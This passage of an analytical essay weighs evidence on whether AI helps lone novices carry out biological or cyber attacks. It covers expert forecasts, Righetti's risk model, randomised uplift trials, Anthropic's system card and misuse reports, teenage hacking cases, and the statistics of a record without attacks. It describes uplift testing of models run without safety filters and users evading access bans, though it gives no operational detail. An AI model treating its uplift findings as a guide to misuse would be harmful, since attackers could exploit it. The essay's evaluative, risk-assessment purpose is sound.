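| Follow-up, all forecasters | None, before they learned the results of a trial with novices | 0.3% |
| | None, after they learned the results | 0.2% |
| | A later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| | A later trial finds that 50% succeed | 1.3% |

At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once every 330 years, and at 1.5%, about once every 67. These are substantial risks, but much smaller than Smith's. Even if his 10% chance of collapse is spread over a century, about one in three of the epidemics in the 0.3% forecast would have to end civilisation to match it.

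The experts' answers to the second and third questions are a little odd. Their median forecast was higher if AI scored well on a test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, even though a high score would only suggest that AI might help attackers, while the other result would be direct evidence that it does. The forecasts are consistent, because a model could meet either condition without the other, but they suggest that the experts didn't distinguish very finely between the two.

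### The date they missed

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament. On three tests of AI ability, specialists had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the scores that AI later achieved. Superforecasters, who had a good record on other subjects, had thought those scores even less likely, giving them 7% to 20%.

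Experts can also overestimate AI. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which AI gave novices no measurable advantage at laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three main tasks, and about 5% did. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, although the groups were small, so chance could explain some of the difference. Smith and Naam cited the missed date as evidence that biologists are too slow to see what AI can do, but these virologists overestimated how much it would help. AI improved at answering questions about experiments sooner than expected, but it gave novices less help with doing experiments than the forecasters predicted.

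The missed date is also not direct evidence about harm. The forecast of 1.5% was conditional on AI passing the test. AI has passed it, but the median forecast was 0.3% again in a survey that Parry and colleagues began no earlier than August 2025, months after o3's result, so 1.5% does not seem to be the experts' current estimate.

There are several possible reasons. The panels weren't identical, some forecasters may not have heard about o3, and others may have trusted companies' safeguards. They may also have changed their minds about what the test measures. Someone who expected AI to pass in 2033 presumably imagined a model that was also far better than o3 at everything else. Or people may overstate how much a hypothetical discovery would change their minds. We can't tell from the surveys which explanations are right, but together they are a good reason to distrust forecasts of the form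 "if AI can do this, the risk will be that".

Medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the follow-up, the middle half of the initial forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That is wider than the hundredfold uncertainty about the largest attack in the invented table. The range of forecasts narrowed after the forecasters learned the trial results, but by then they had also seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may be due to conformity.

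### Multiplying out the lone attacker

The institute's question covers every kind of culprit. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes the opposite approach and models only the lone attacker, whom he defines as one to five people not directed by a state or a terrorist organisation. He works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. In his model,

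expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

A is the number of people with enough money to try, and L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory. O is the share of that group who could also overcome the practical obstacles and avoid the police, and R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths, which is a tenth of the institute's threshold. D is the number of deaths if it does.

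Righetti estimates the first four quantities separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. His baseline is a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic. He then supposes that a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of the science and engineering graduates to make a virus, and that AI can also help them draw up a competent plan. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance rises to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year.

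Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives the implied size of each epidemic:

12,000 ÷ (0.0100 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million deaths.

Yet Righetti's own figure for D is 2.5 million. The difference seems to arise because his headline death tolls are medians from computer simulations, whereas expected deaths should be an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull far above the median. His range for the AI scenario is about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the distribution has the usual lopsided (log-normal) shape, the average is nearer 60,000 than his median of 14,000, so his headline figure may understate the expected deaths his assumptions imply.

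The assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. Multiplying Righetti's central values by hand gives nearly the same results as his simulations, and it allows us to add his changes one at a time. (His tables label O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the results only come out right if it is the share who get through.)

| Assumption added | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
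| Science graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success rises from 20% to 40%, and other people's from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The imagined trial would measure only the rise among science graduates, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. Nearly half comes from the assumption that more people would attempt an attack if they knew that AI made success more likely, which is plausible but which no laboratory trial could show. AI's help with planning adds nothing in this calculation, because Righetti assumes that it is roughly offset by the lower ability of the people who would now get that far.

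The same calculations show which kind of lone attacker is representative. Without AI's help, biologists with doctorates account for about 74% of the risk, although they are far less than 1% of the people in the model. In the AI scenario their share falls to 21%, while science graduates account for 60% and everyone else for 18%. An angry teenager would be in that last group, and few teenagers have the $10,000 or more that the model requires. The model leaves out states and organised groups and assumes that AI helps beginners a great deal, but its typical attacker still has a science degree.

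Righetti has the least evidence about willingness. He assumes that about three in ten million capable biologists would try in a given year, and about one in thirty million capable science graduates. These figures quantify Manheim's point that hardly anyone wants mass death. If the true figures were ten times higher or lower, the yearly chance of an epidemic would change by about the same factor.

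Righetti puts the chance that an attack starts an epidemic at roughly 20%. That estimate assumes a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could start one. The model's risk from known viruses would fall to zero for every attacker if no such design exists, and would be two and a half times as high if one certainly does. When participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey considered whether such a design exists, their answers clustered around two widely separated values, and Righetti gave the survey little weight on this point. His 40% is a reasonable way to express doubt, but it describes neither camp's view, and Wilke and Esvelt could both reject it.

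Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model. One was Rocco Casagrande, who had carried the test tubes into the White House briefing. The reviewers' median forecast was that the yearly chance would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is fairly close to Righetti's result. This is weak confirmation of the model, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning before they gave their own. Righetti acknowledges that this risked anchoring them to his numbers, and says he accepted the risk to get better-informed answers. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap.

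### A 12% chance of what?

Surveys of AI experts have produced much higher figures. Saeri and colleagues asked each member of their panel to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for the risks in their own field. On average, experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The average was 12% assuming governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

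The biosecurity experts' 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5% over five years, so the AI experts' 21% is about 14 times as high. But the two groups were answering different questions. Saeri and colleagues counted $100 billion cyberattacks that kill nobody as catastrophes, along with sufficiently grave damage to democracy or privacy. Their experts may also have been unusually worried, since people choose fields that concern them and volunteer for such surveys.

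The answer format may have raised the estimates. Someone dividing 100 points among five boxes may feel that every box should get a few. All 24 risks in the survey, from cyberattacks to unequal access to AI's benefits, received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, which is surprising given how different they are. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 71% or more. Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against combining the estimates like this, because the risks overlap and one catastrophe could make another more likely. They also say that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

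Axios reported the 12% in its article about AI leaders' private fear of a killer pathogen. It gave the $100 billion definition and correctly said that the category includes help with biological weapons. But a reader who has just pictured a silent plague will probably take 12% as the chance of one, and the survey has no separate figure for that. The biosecurity experts' forecast is a much better guide to the risk of a plague, and it is far lower even though it also covers smaller epidemics and probably accidents.

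Answers also depend on whom researchers ask. Kestin and Soares adapted their question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment from a 2023 survey, in which the median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 5%. Before the talk, the median answer from their Harvard audience was about 50%. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap to several causes, including an audience that had chosen to come, a reminder in the question that AI companies would proceed "unimpeded", and two more years of progress in AI.

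Field studied why AI experts disagree. His respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, with some seeing AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off and others expecting advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Experts who knew less about the technical literature on AI safety tended to worry less, and Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. He thinks public debate may be partly to blame, because it often presents "cartoonish versions" of the concerns.

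That would matter to anyone who defends vivid examples, but Field's evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing one central concept and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field didn't test whether cartoonish versions had put anyone off. His two clusters are also a poor guide to views on misuse, because someone who sees AI as an obedient tool could worry more about terrorists using it than someone who expects it to disobey would.

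### Experts and the wording of questions

The wording of a question affects experts' forecasts too. The professional forecasters in Istanbul, for example, rated an invasion of Poland together with a diplomatic break as likelier than the break alone. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers in some questions how likely AI was to reach a milestone by a certain year, and in others by what year it would have a certain chance of doing so. Either kind of answer describes the same forecast, yet the wording affected the results on every prediction question. The survey team knew of no good reason to prefer one version, so they averaged the two.

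The wording of a question has its largest effect on estimates of small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were almost a million times lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. The paper suggests that AI researchers' training may give them some protection from this effect, but not necessarily immunity. If the effect on biosecurity experts were only a thousandth as large, their estimates would still differ nearly a thousandfold, much more than the fivefold difference between 0.3% and 1.5%.

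Breaking up a question could bias the answer in either direction. Righetti divided attackers into groups, which risked the exaggeration that unpacking can cause, and divided an attack into steps, which risked the multiple-stage fallacy. He tried to correct for this by showing reviewers the result of their own numbers and asking for an overall judgement. Several changed the answer a little, but they had just seen the model's result, so their final judgements weren't an independent check on it.

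Researchers can also misreport what they asked. After a critic who writes as titotal examined *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about its panel of AI experts, the institute revised the post and its report. It had misdescribed a question that asked respondents to predict other people's predictions. Answers to such a question may differ from respondents' own forecasts, since someone who believes 5% may expect most colleagues to say 20%.

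Researchers could test whether a story such as Smith's influences specialists by randomly assigning them to one of three versions of the epidemic question. The first would be the question alone, the second would list several kinds of attacker, and the third would begin with the teenager. Detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) between any two versions would take about 64 people per version, or 192 in all, over four times as many experts as in the 2025 study.

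### Thorstad's objection

Some sceptics think that too little evidence supports such numbers, however carefully researchers ask for them. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) examines one of the best-known estimates. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, gives a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord's grounds for the figure include laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of cheap biotechnology. Thorstad finds that these are mostly facts sceptics already accept, and that none of them shows that anyone could cause such a catastrophe.

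Thorstad also thinks Ord chose his facts selectively. Ord reports that the Soviet programme had 9,000 scientists and stockpiled tons of smallpox and plague. Thorstad quotes a specialist who judged that in 20 years the programme "really didn't get that far" towards weapons that would change the outcome of a battle. This only partly weakens Esvelt's use of the same programme, because an army wants a weapon it can aim and control. An epidemic can't be aimed or controlled, so the programme could have failed by military standards and still produced something terrible.

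A reader of Thorstad's post objected that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that nobody can yet have empirical evidence about amateur biology in 2085, which may be far more dangerous than it is today. That is true, so a lack of evidence today doesn't refute Ord's estimate. But it doesn't favor one in 30 over one in 3,000, and Thorstad's complaint was that Ord had given no reason for such a high figure.

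Thorstad was criticising much stronger claims than those of the Forecasting Research Institute or Righetti. Spread evenly over 80 years, Ord's figure is about 0.04% a year. For both that and the institute's 0.3% to be right, roughly one in seven epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people would have to be an existential catastrophe, so someone can easily accept the institute's number and reject Ord's.

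Part of the objection still applies, because collecting guesses from 46 people doesn't create evidence that none of them had. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research on AI models available at the time, described the existing studies as "nascent" and often speculative. It called for a sound account of how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test that account. Righetti has supplied a clear account, but he rates the evidence for three of his six quantities as low.

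Forecasters can reply that they have a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions from 2022 had resolved by mid-2025, and that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall. However, accuracy on questions that resolve within three years is weak evidence of accuracy about rare disasters. Even a century without a large human-caused epidemic would do little to show whether the true yearly chance of one was 0.3% or 0.03%, because the probability of such a century is 74% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower.

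Righetti's better reply is that a model with explicit numbers lets people see exactly where they disagree. Sceptics rely on probabilities too. When Wilke says that nobody need worry for a few decades, he must think the yearly chance is very small. If he entered his own figures in the model's online version, readers could see whether he differs from Righetti about laboratory skill, willingness or what viruses can do. Explicit numbers don't make the result true, and people may quote the 12,000 deaths and forget the assumptions. But critics can attack a stated assumption without guessing what the other side believes, which makes straw men less likely.

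Even so, discussion may not lead people to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The institute asked them to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most. Parry and colleagues did something similar for biology. They asked forecasters how different results from the novice trial would change their estimates, before the forecasters knew the actual results. Once they knew, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

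## Trials and recorded cases: how typical is the lone novice?

The trial that led so many of those forecasters to lower their estimates is the most direct test so far of one part of Smith's story, that AI can make up for a lack of training. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 adults who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, without a teacher, on harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus.

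*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

Most participants were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so they were probably better prepared than Smith's "dumb angry teenager". They also had a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies they needed. But they could work only four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home, limits that a determined attacker wouldn't have.

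### What the trial could have missed

Active Site chose how many people to recruit by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, which left only nine successes to compare. This reduced the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI doubles the odds of success, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that. If AI triples the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

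The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 AI didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that it didn't double the small number who succeed. A doubling could matter a great deal to someone worried about rare attackers.

The AI group did better on other measures. On one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the internet group did, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes "a positive trend". The lead at 21 stages is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because a group with more people past an early stage will usually be ahead at the later ones too. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a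 typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that chatbots were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

That last detail fits a popular explanation of the result: laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by doing rather than by reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The task they examined began with a choice that participants could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this choice right, but in their last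 attempt only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The transcripts showed that the chatbots had often given bad advice.

Twelve people in the AI group completed this task, so the success rate at the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work. But completing this task was the only one of the 22 stages at which the internet group did better, as one would expect if bad advice was holding the AI group back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial used models available between June and August 2025, so it may understate how much a novice would gain from AI now.

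Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so they warn against relying on inexperience for security. The trial gives them some support, because about 6% of the novices finished the core tasks without a teacher, whether or not they had AI. But participants did each task separately and never had to find a laboratory, buy supplies or hide what they were doing. The trial's researchers caution against concluding that these novices could carry out a whole project alone.

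### Tests on paper and newer models

Earlier studies of AI and biological attack mostly tested planning. In a study that the American research organisation RAND published in 2024, small teams planned an imaginary attack, some with AI and some with only the internet. Experts judged how workable the plans were, and AI made no significant difference. Users of one model scored slightly higher than the internet teams and users of another slightly lower. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models were weak by present standards. It also tested teams rather than people working alone.

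In a later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). AI models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. These findings are compatible with those of Active Site's trial, which measured laboratory results rather than answers to problems.

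Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) assesses a much newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company offers only to vetted users. According to the summary, the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. In the detailed section, however, Anthropic says that it is hard to be fully confident whether the model has reached this level, and that it treats the model as though it has, as a precaution. The company's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, which rules out most teenagers.

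The evidence in the card consists largely of computer-based tests and experts' ratings of written plans. Biologists gave the model a median score of two out of four for helpfulness, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The model also made errors, including badly wrong quantities. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans. On this evidence, a trained person still gets more out of the same AI than a beginner, as Moulange's S-shaped curve also predicts for people in the middle.

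### Who has carried out biological attacks

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible, had a doctorate in microbiology and had worked for decades in an army biodefence laboratory. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so the case against him never went to trial.

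Groups with money and training have done no better. In 1984, a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill to try to influence a local election. It had its own medical clinic and a nurse among the plotters, but it killed nobody. Aum Shinrikyo was rich and had scientifically trained members, but its biological attacks killed nobody either. Its nerve gas attack in Tokyo killed 14 people, and Manheim told Transformer that the toll could have been far higher if the cult had known how to carry out the attack properly.

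The recorded cases include lone amateurs, but their attacks did little harm. In 2013 a martial arts instructor in Mississippi and an actress in Texas separately mailed letters containing a toxin to President Obama, and nobody died.

These cases probably overstate the skill of the typical person who attempts an attack. An amateur who gives up after a failed experiment at home leaves no victims and may never be noticed. If there are many such amateurs, AI could help some of them succeed, and the record of past attacks would give little warning. This is the best argument for worrying about novices, although nobody knows how many such amateurs exist.

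The biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed, some with decades of laboratory experience, said attacks are so rare because biological weapons are both hard to make and bad as weapons. An attacker can't control when or where an epidemic spreads, and can't vaccinate their own side without revealing the plan. Bombs and guns are cheaper, quicker and more predictable, and AI also makes conventional attacks easier to plan.

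The argument that biological weapons are bad weapons applies well to states and to terrorists with a political aim, but not to Smith's teenager, who wants everyone dead and so has no reason to care where the virus goes. Attacks by people like that must be rare because they are difficult or because few people want to carry them out. Transformer points out that nearly 10,000 Americans earn doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year and that attacks are still extremely rare. This suggests that few people with the skill have a motive, but it doesn't show how common motive is among everyone else. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks have ever occurred, too few to establish whether lack of knowledge stops people.

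Experts also disagree about how many people could make a dangerous virus today. Olvera asked two specialists for the number in the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, and Michael Montague, who works on quantum biology and biosecurity, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly over how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working in secret. Because informed estimates of the present number differ by a factor of about a hundred, nobody can say with any precision how many people AI would add.

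Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Transformer's own example was a disgruntled virology postdoc, who is much more like Ivins than like the boy in Smith's essay.

### Anthropic's five biologists

AI companies, unlike historians, can see what people ask for before anything happens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used its models for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic calls these people working scientists, and most of the projects had links to state-backed research, so none of them fits the picture of the lone novice. In all five cases, people evaded the company's ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm", so it would be wrong to describe the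 cases as attempted attacks.

Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presents as fact what Anthropic had described as a possibility, though the article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that nobody announces "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to kill everybody. The New York Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, is more careful, but the article quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before publication and found "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity in it.

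Chat records are poor evidence of intent in a field where the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic argues that sophisticated people make dangerous work look innocent, and that many scientists in the Soviet weapons programme didn't know what their research was for. Both points are sound, but they don't make an innocent-looking request suspicious. If weapons scientists and vaccine scientists would ask the same question, the question isn't evidence of which kind of scientist is asking.

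Evading the ban isn't much better evidence of harmful intent, since an ordinary researcher in a banned country also has a reason to do it. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The records show more about the users' ability. These users were trained, and at least some seem to have had access to specialised laboratories. One had the model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. In another case, safety filters limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that their help was mainly clerical. But these case studies have no comparison group, so they can't measure uplift. A biologist who saved a week by using Claude might have done the same work a week later without it.

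The cases also can't show what share of would-be attackers are scientists, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and novel and says that they aren't typical. Anthropic would have little reason to write up a teenager whom a filter stopped at the first question, and its records would never include one who used a model on his own computer. The cases do show that institutions with trained staff want these tools badly enough to get around a ban, which supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint that the field studies lone wolves too much.

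### Teenagers who hack

Young offenders are much easier to find in cybercrime. The Tokyo police have announced at least three cases since early 2025 in which they suspect minors of using ChatGPT.

The youngest suspects were three boys aged 14, 15 and 16. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) reports that they allegedly used the chatbot to write a program that fraudulently obtained mobile phone contracts. According to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025), the police suspect them of making ¥7.5 million (roughly $50,000) by reselling the lines. They also allegedly bought stolen login details from an online acquaintance, which would mean they depended on other criminals as well as on AI.

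In December 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of about 7.25 million sets of customer records from a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he admitted the charges and told investigators it was fun to find weaknesses in systems. He appeared to have acted alone until July 2026, when police arrested another young man over the same attack. The second suspect, who was in high school at the time, denies part of the allegations, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026).

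Also in July, the police arrested a 15-year-old who had allegedly cancelled more than 46,000 subscriptions to an anime streaming service, which had to suspend operations temporarily. The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* says that he used ChatGPT to automate the attack. But according to Hiru News, he told the police that he had written the original code himself and turned to ChatGPT because the code ran too slowly. If so, he could already program, and AI improved his work.

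These reports come from one police force and mostly describe allegations, so they can't show how common such offences are or whether AI is making them more common. Teenagers have also committed such offences without AI. In 2000, for example, a 15-year-old Canadian knocked Yahoo and CNN offline.

The clearest example of AI apparently turning someone into a hacker involves an adult. OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes* (2026) describes a 26-year-old who taught himself with chatbots, tried to delete his own arrest warrants from police databases and later cost a gaming website more than 200,000 baht (about $6,000). The entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details may be inaccurate. The case fits the lone novice better than any of the Japanese cases do, but the damage was small.

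*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same question, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people of varying skill a series of hacking challenges, half of them with AI. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical training. Most of the estimates weren't statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

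This seems to contradict Moulange's picture, in which people in the middle gain the most. Both can be true if an easy task puts novices in the middle of the curve and trained people near the top, where they have little left to gain. On a hard task, novices would be back at the bottom, where they would gain less. A trial of easy tasks can therefore make AI seem to narrow the gap between novices and trained people, while the same AI mostly helps skilled people with the attacks that matter most.

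Anthropic makes a bolder claim about hacking in its September report, where it says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between individuals and state-sponsored teams. It describes individuals who ran campaigns against many victims while AI agents did most of the work. The company has no comparison group here either, but the claim is more plausible than it would be for biology. Software agents can carry out an intrusion themselves and find out within seconds whether a step worked, whereas a biologist has to handle materials and may wait days for a result.

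### Which parts of the story are realistic

| Part of the story | Biological attacks | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is a teenager | None in the attacks described above | Well documented, from the age of 14 |
| The attacker acts alone | Ivins, if the FBI was right, and the senders of the toxin letters | Some cases, though accomplices may turn up later |
| The attacker is a novice | Only in attacks that killed nobody | The Thai fugitive, and partly the Japanese boys |
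| Very many people die | None since the 1980s | None in these cases |

Every part except the last has happened somewhere, but no case in the table combines the first three in biology. Smith's story includes all four, so by the conjunction rule it can't be more likely than its least likely part.

The attacker's age is the easiest detail to drop from the example, because a 35-year-old with the same grievance would be just as dangerous. Transformer notes that the average American mass shooter is in his mid-thirties. A lone attacker is realistic in both fields. Whether a novice could succeed is harder to judge, because the best laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and better AI would change this part of the example most. Critics who say today that novices can't do it should say which model they mean.

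The harm-weighted argument depends on a scale of harm that none of these cases reached. Critics can reasonably ask why anyone should fear something that has never happened.

### How much a quiet record proves

Suppose that an event has the same probability *p* every year and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were so high that this chance fell below 5%, the quiet years would be surprising, so a common convention is to treat such values as ruled out. The highest value that survives solves

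(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate unless *n* is small.

| Years without the event | Upper bound from the rule | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 45 | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

About 45 years without a bioterrorist attack that killed 100,000 people are therefore compatible with a yearly chance as high as 6%. The biosecurity experts' 0.3% and the 1% in the GovAI model's AI scenario are both far below that limit, and so is Smith's 10% if he meant it to cover a decade. We can't tell from the historical record which of them is right. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would take a thousand years without such an attack.

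Counting person-years instead of years doesn't change the upper bound on the annual risk. If 100,000 people have had the necessary skill for 25 years, that makes 2.5 million person-years without a catastrophe, and the rule gives an upper bound of about one in 800,000 per person per year. Multiplying this by the 100,000 people gives 12% a year, the same as 3/25.

However, a yearly chance of 6% is only an upper bound. The record doesn't rule it out, but that is no reason to believe it. If the true chance were 6% a year, the probability of 45 quiet years would be about 6%. If it were 0.3%, the probability would be about 87%. The record is therefore about 14 times as probable under the lower figure, and so supports it over the higher one.

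The calculation also assumes that the probability stays the same, but people who warn about AI say that it is rising. Only the years with capable AI are relevant to their claim. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so there have been about four such years, and the exact upper bound on the yearly probability after four years without a catastrophe is 53%. The absence of an AI-assisted catastrophe so far therefore provides almost no evidence about today's models.

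Smaller attacks would provide evidence sooner. In the invented table in the first section, attacks that kill about ten people have a yearly chance of 10%. If AI raised their rate to an average of one a year, there would be only about a 5% chance of three years without any, so three such years could be evidence against an increase that large. This would tell us about large attacks only if AI makes small and large attacks more common together. Someone who fears only a single undetected supervirus would have no reason to expect small attacks first.

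## Earlier worst-case examples and how they turned out

Past attacks are weak evidence of what today's AI might make possible, so people on both sides also argue from older warnings about other dangers. Those who fear misuse often cite the physicist who dismissed atomic energy a few years before others released it. Sceptics prefer the bioterrorism scares of the 1990s and 2000s. Most of these stories have been simplified in the retelling.

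### A student's bomb and a Boy Scout's reactor

In the 1970s John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who needed a good mark in an arms control seminar, wrote a term paper on how to design an atomic bomb, using public sources and one shrewd guess. *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Lange's article for Princeton alumni, recounts that Phillips got an A, and that he and the physicist Freeman Dyson, one of his teachers, went to the press to show that no real nuclear secrets were left. Einstein and Oppenheimer had made the same point in the 1940s, but the public noticed only after Phillips's paper.

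Phillips's paper supported the claim that secrecy was a poor defence. It didn't show that a student could build a bomb, because he had no plutonium and people argued for months about whether his design would work. No student has built one in the nearly fifty years since, so people who laughed at the idea were right about that, but they had no answer to the point about secrecy. The case is less reassuring about biology, because governments can guard plutonium, whereas Esvelt was able to buy the ingredients for the test tubes that Casagrande took to the White House.

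Lange writes that the French and the Pakistanis phoned Phillips to ask for a copy of the paper, and that he politely refused. Time magazine wrote that the government had to classify the paper and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips, but Lange mentions neither in his long account.

According to the publisher's description of Ken Silverstein's *The Radioactive Boy Scout*, an American Boy Scout named David Hahn posed as a physics professor to get information from the government and built a crude device that gave off toxic levels of radiation. The Environmental Protection Agency buried his laboratory at a dump in Utah. The headline of Silverstein's 1998 article, which Boing Boing's *Radioactive Boy Scout original article now online* (2007) reproduces, says that a teenager "attempts" to build a reactor, but the British publisher of the book, *The Radioactive Boyscout*, says that he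 built one.

That change of verb matters to anyone who uses Hahn as a precedent. If he built a reactor, his case shows that a determined teenager can finish a project that normally takes a team of engineers, whereas an attempt shows only that one can fool officials and make a dangerous mess. Even an attempt lends some support to Smith's story, because Hahn was young, untrained and unsupervised. But he wanted to do science, not to hurt anyone, and the result was a clean-up.

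### "Not a matter of whether; just when"

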